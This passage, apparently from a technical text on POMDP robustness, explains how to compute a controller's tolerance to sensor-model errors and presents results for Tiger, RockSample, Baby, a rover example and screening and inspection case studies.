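Signals that are impossible under O₀ must remain impossible. A controller reacts directly to signals and never recomputes beliefs with the true kernel, so this analysis includes the effect of misspecified beliefs.

A larger δ allows every kernel that a smaller one does, so the controller's worst-case value never rises as δ grows. Bisection can therefore find the threshold by testing the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1, keeping the half that contains the threshold, and repeating. Locating the threshold to within 10⁻⁷ takes 24 halvings. If the evaluations are exact, the lower end of the final interval is a safe answer.

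Each test requires the controller's worst-case value for one δ. If the sensor error may change at every step, the worst-case error can be chosen independently for each pair of hidden state and memory state. Kraske and colleagues split each step into a hidden move and a signal, each discounted by √γ. Putting intervals on the combined probabilities instead would allow combinations that no sensor can produce. The whole search then takes polynomial time.

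If the error is constant, the same unknown probability appears in several pairs. The algorithm first treats these appearances as independent, which gives a conservative bound, and then divides the range of possible values into smaller regions until the bound is tight. This takes exponential time in the worst case, and no polynomial method exists unless P = NP. The tolerance for a changing error is faster to calculate and never larger than the tolerance for a constant one, so it is safe to use in both cases.

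The tolerances for changing errors vary widely across three standard problems. In Tiger, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before choosing which to open. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks, here on a 5 × 5 grid. In Baby, the agent decides when to feed a baby that may be crying for a reason other than hunger.

| Acceptable loss | Tiger | RockSample | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
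| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

In Tiger, an error of less than half a percentage point can reduce the value by 5%. In RockSample, no sensor error can reduce it by more than about 35%, so the tolerance reaches 1. Kraske and colleagues also drew at least 100,000 random constant kernels at the extremes of each range. The worst of them reduced the value as much as the worst changing error did, so the faster calculation was not noticeably pessimistic for these controllers.

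It also scales much better. It took about 31 minutes on a RockSample problem with 16,385 hidden states and a controller with 47 memory states. The method for constant errors took three and a half hours on a version with 6,273 states, and ran out of memory on a Tiger problem with only 14 states.

In a small rover problem, constant and changing sensor errors give different tolerances. A corridor is passable if its sand grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and the rover measures size first, then texture. Suppose the grains are actually large and angular, so the corridor is impassable. The most harmful error would make the rover more likely to read "smooth" after reading "large", but "angular" after reading "small". Only an error that changes with the size reading can do both. For an acceptable loss of 10%, the tolerance is 0.1078 for a constant error and 0.1006 for a changing one.

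Two other case studies show how a designer could use the results:

- A cancer-screening policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years with a test that misses 20% of early cancers and gives false alarms in 5% of healthy patients. The tolerance reaches 1 at an acceptable loss of about 48 of these years, so no error in the test can cost more than that.
- Two inspection policies each let through about 1 in 100 faulty parts, one using a machine with 99% accuracy and the other a machine with about 90%. The policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates far more measurement error, until the acceptable share of accepted faulty parts nears one half.

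For the machine's three-state controller, the accuracy threshold of 0.735 from the previous section gives a tolerance of about 0.065 for a loss of 0.3. The general bounds are not useful in this case. The calculation covers only one controller, though, and assumes that the transition kernel is exact. It also gives a single δ for the whole sensor, and Kraske and colleagues leave open how to find which signal probabilities matter most.

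### A small loss is not a worst-case guarantee

The bounds of Demirci and colleagues measure loss against the best policy for the true model, so a policy with a small loss can still have a poor worst case. Suppose P(bad) = 0.5 and the operator hears one signal from an alarm with a nominal accuracy of 0.8 and a true accuracy between 0.7 and 0.9. The operator can name the machine's state and earn 1 if right, or call a mechanic and earn 0.75 for certain. The nominal policy is to trust the alarm. It never loses more than 0.05 compared with the best policy for the true accuracy, but its expected earnings can fall to 0.7. Calling the mechanic loses 0.15 if the accuracy is 0.9, but it has the better worst case, and no bound on the nominal policy's loss would show this.

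When the model's errors are large, the bounds are too loose to be useful. If an alarm with accuracy 0.9 may be wired backwards, then e_O = 0.8 and the bound on E is 2.4, but no two belief kernels for the machine can be more than 1 apart. An operator who trusts the alarm is right with probability 0.1 if the wiring is reversed, while the previous section's plan of testing the wiring first guarantees a probability of 0.82.
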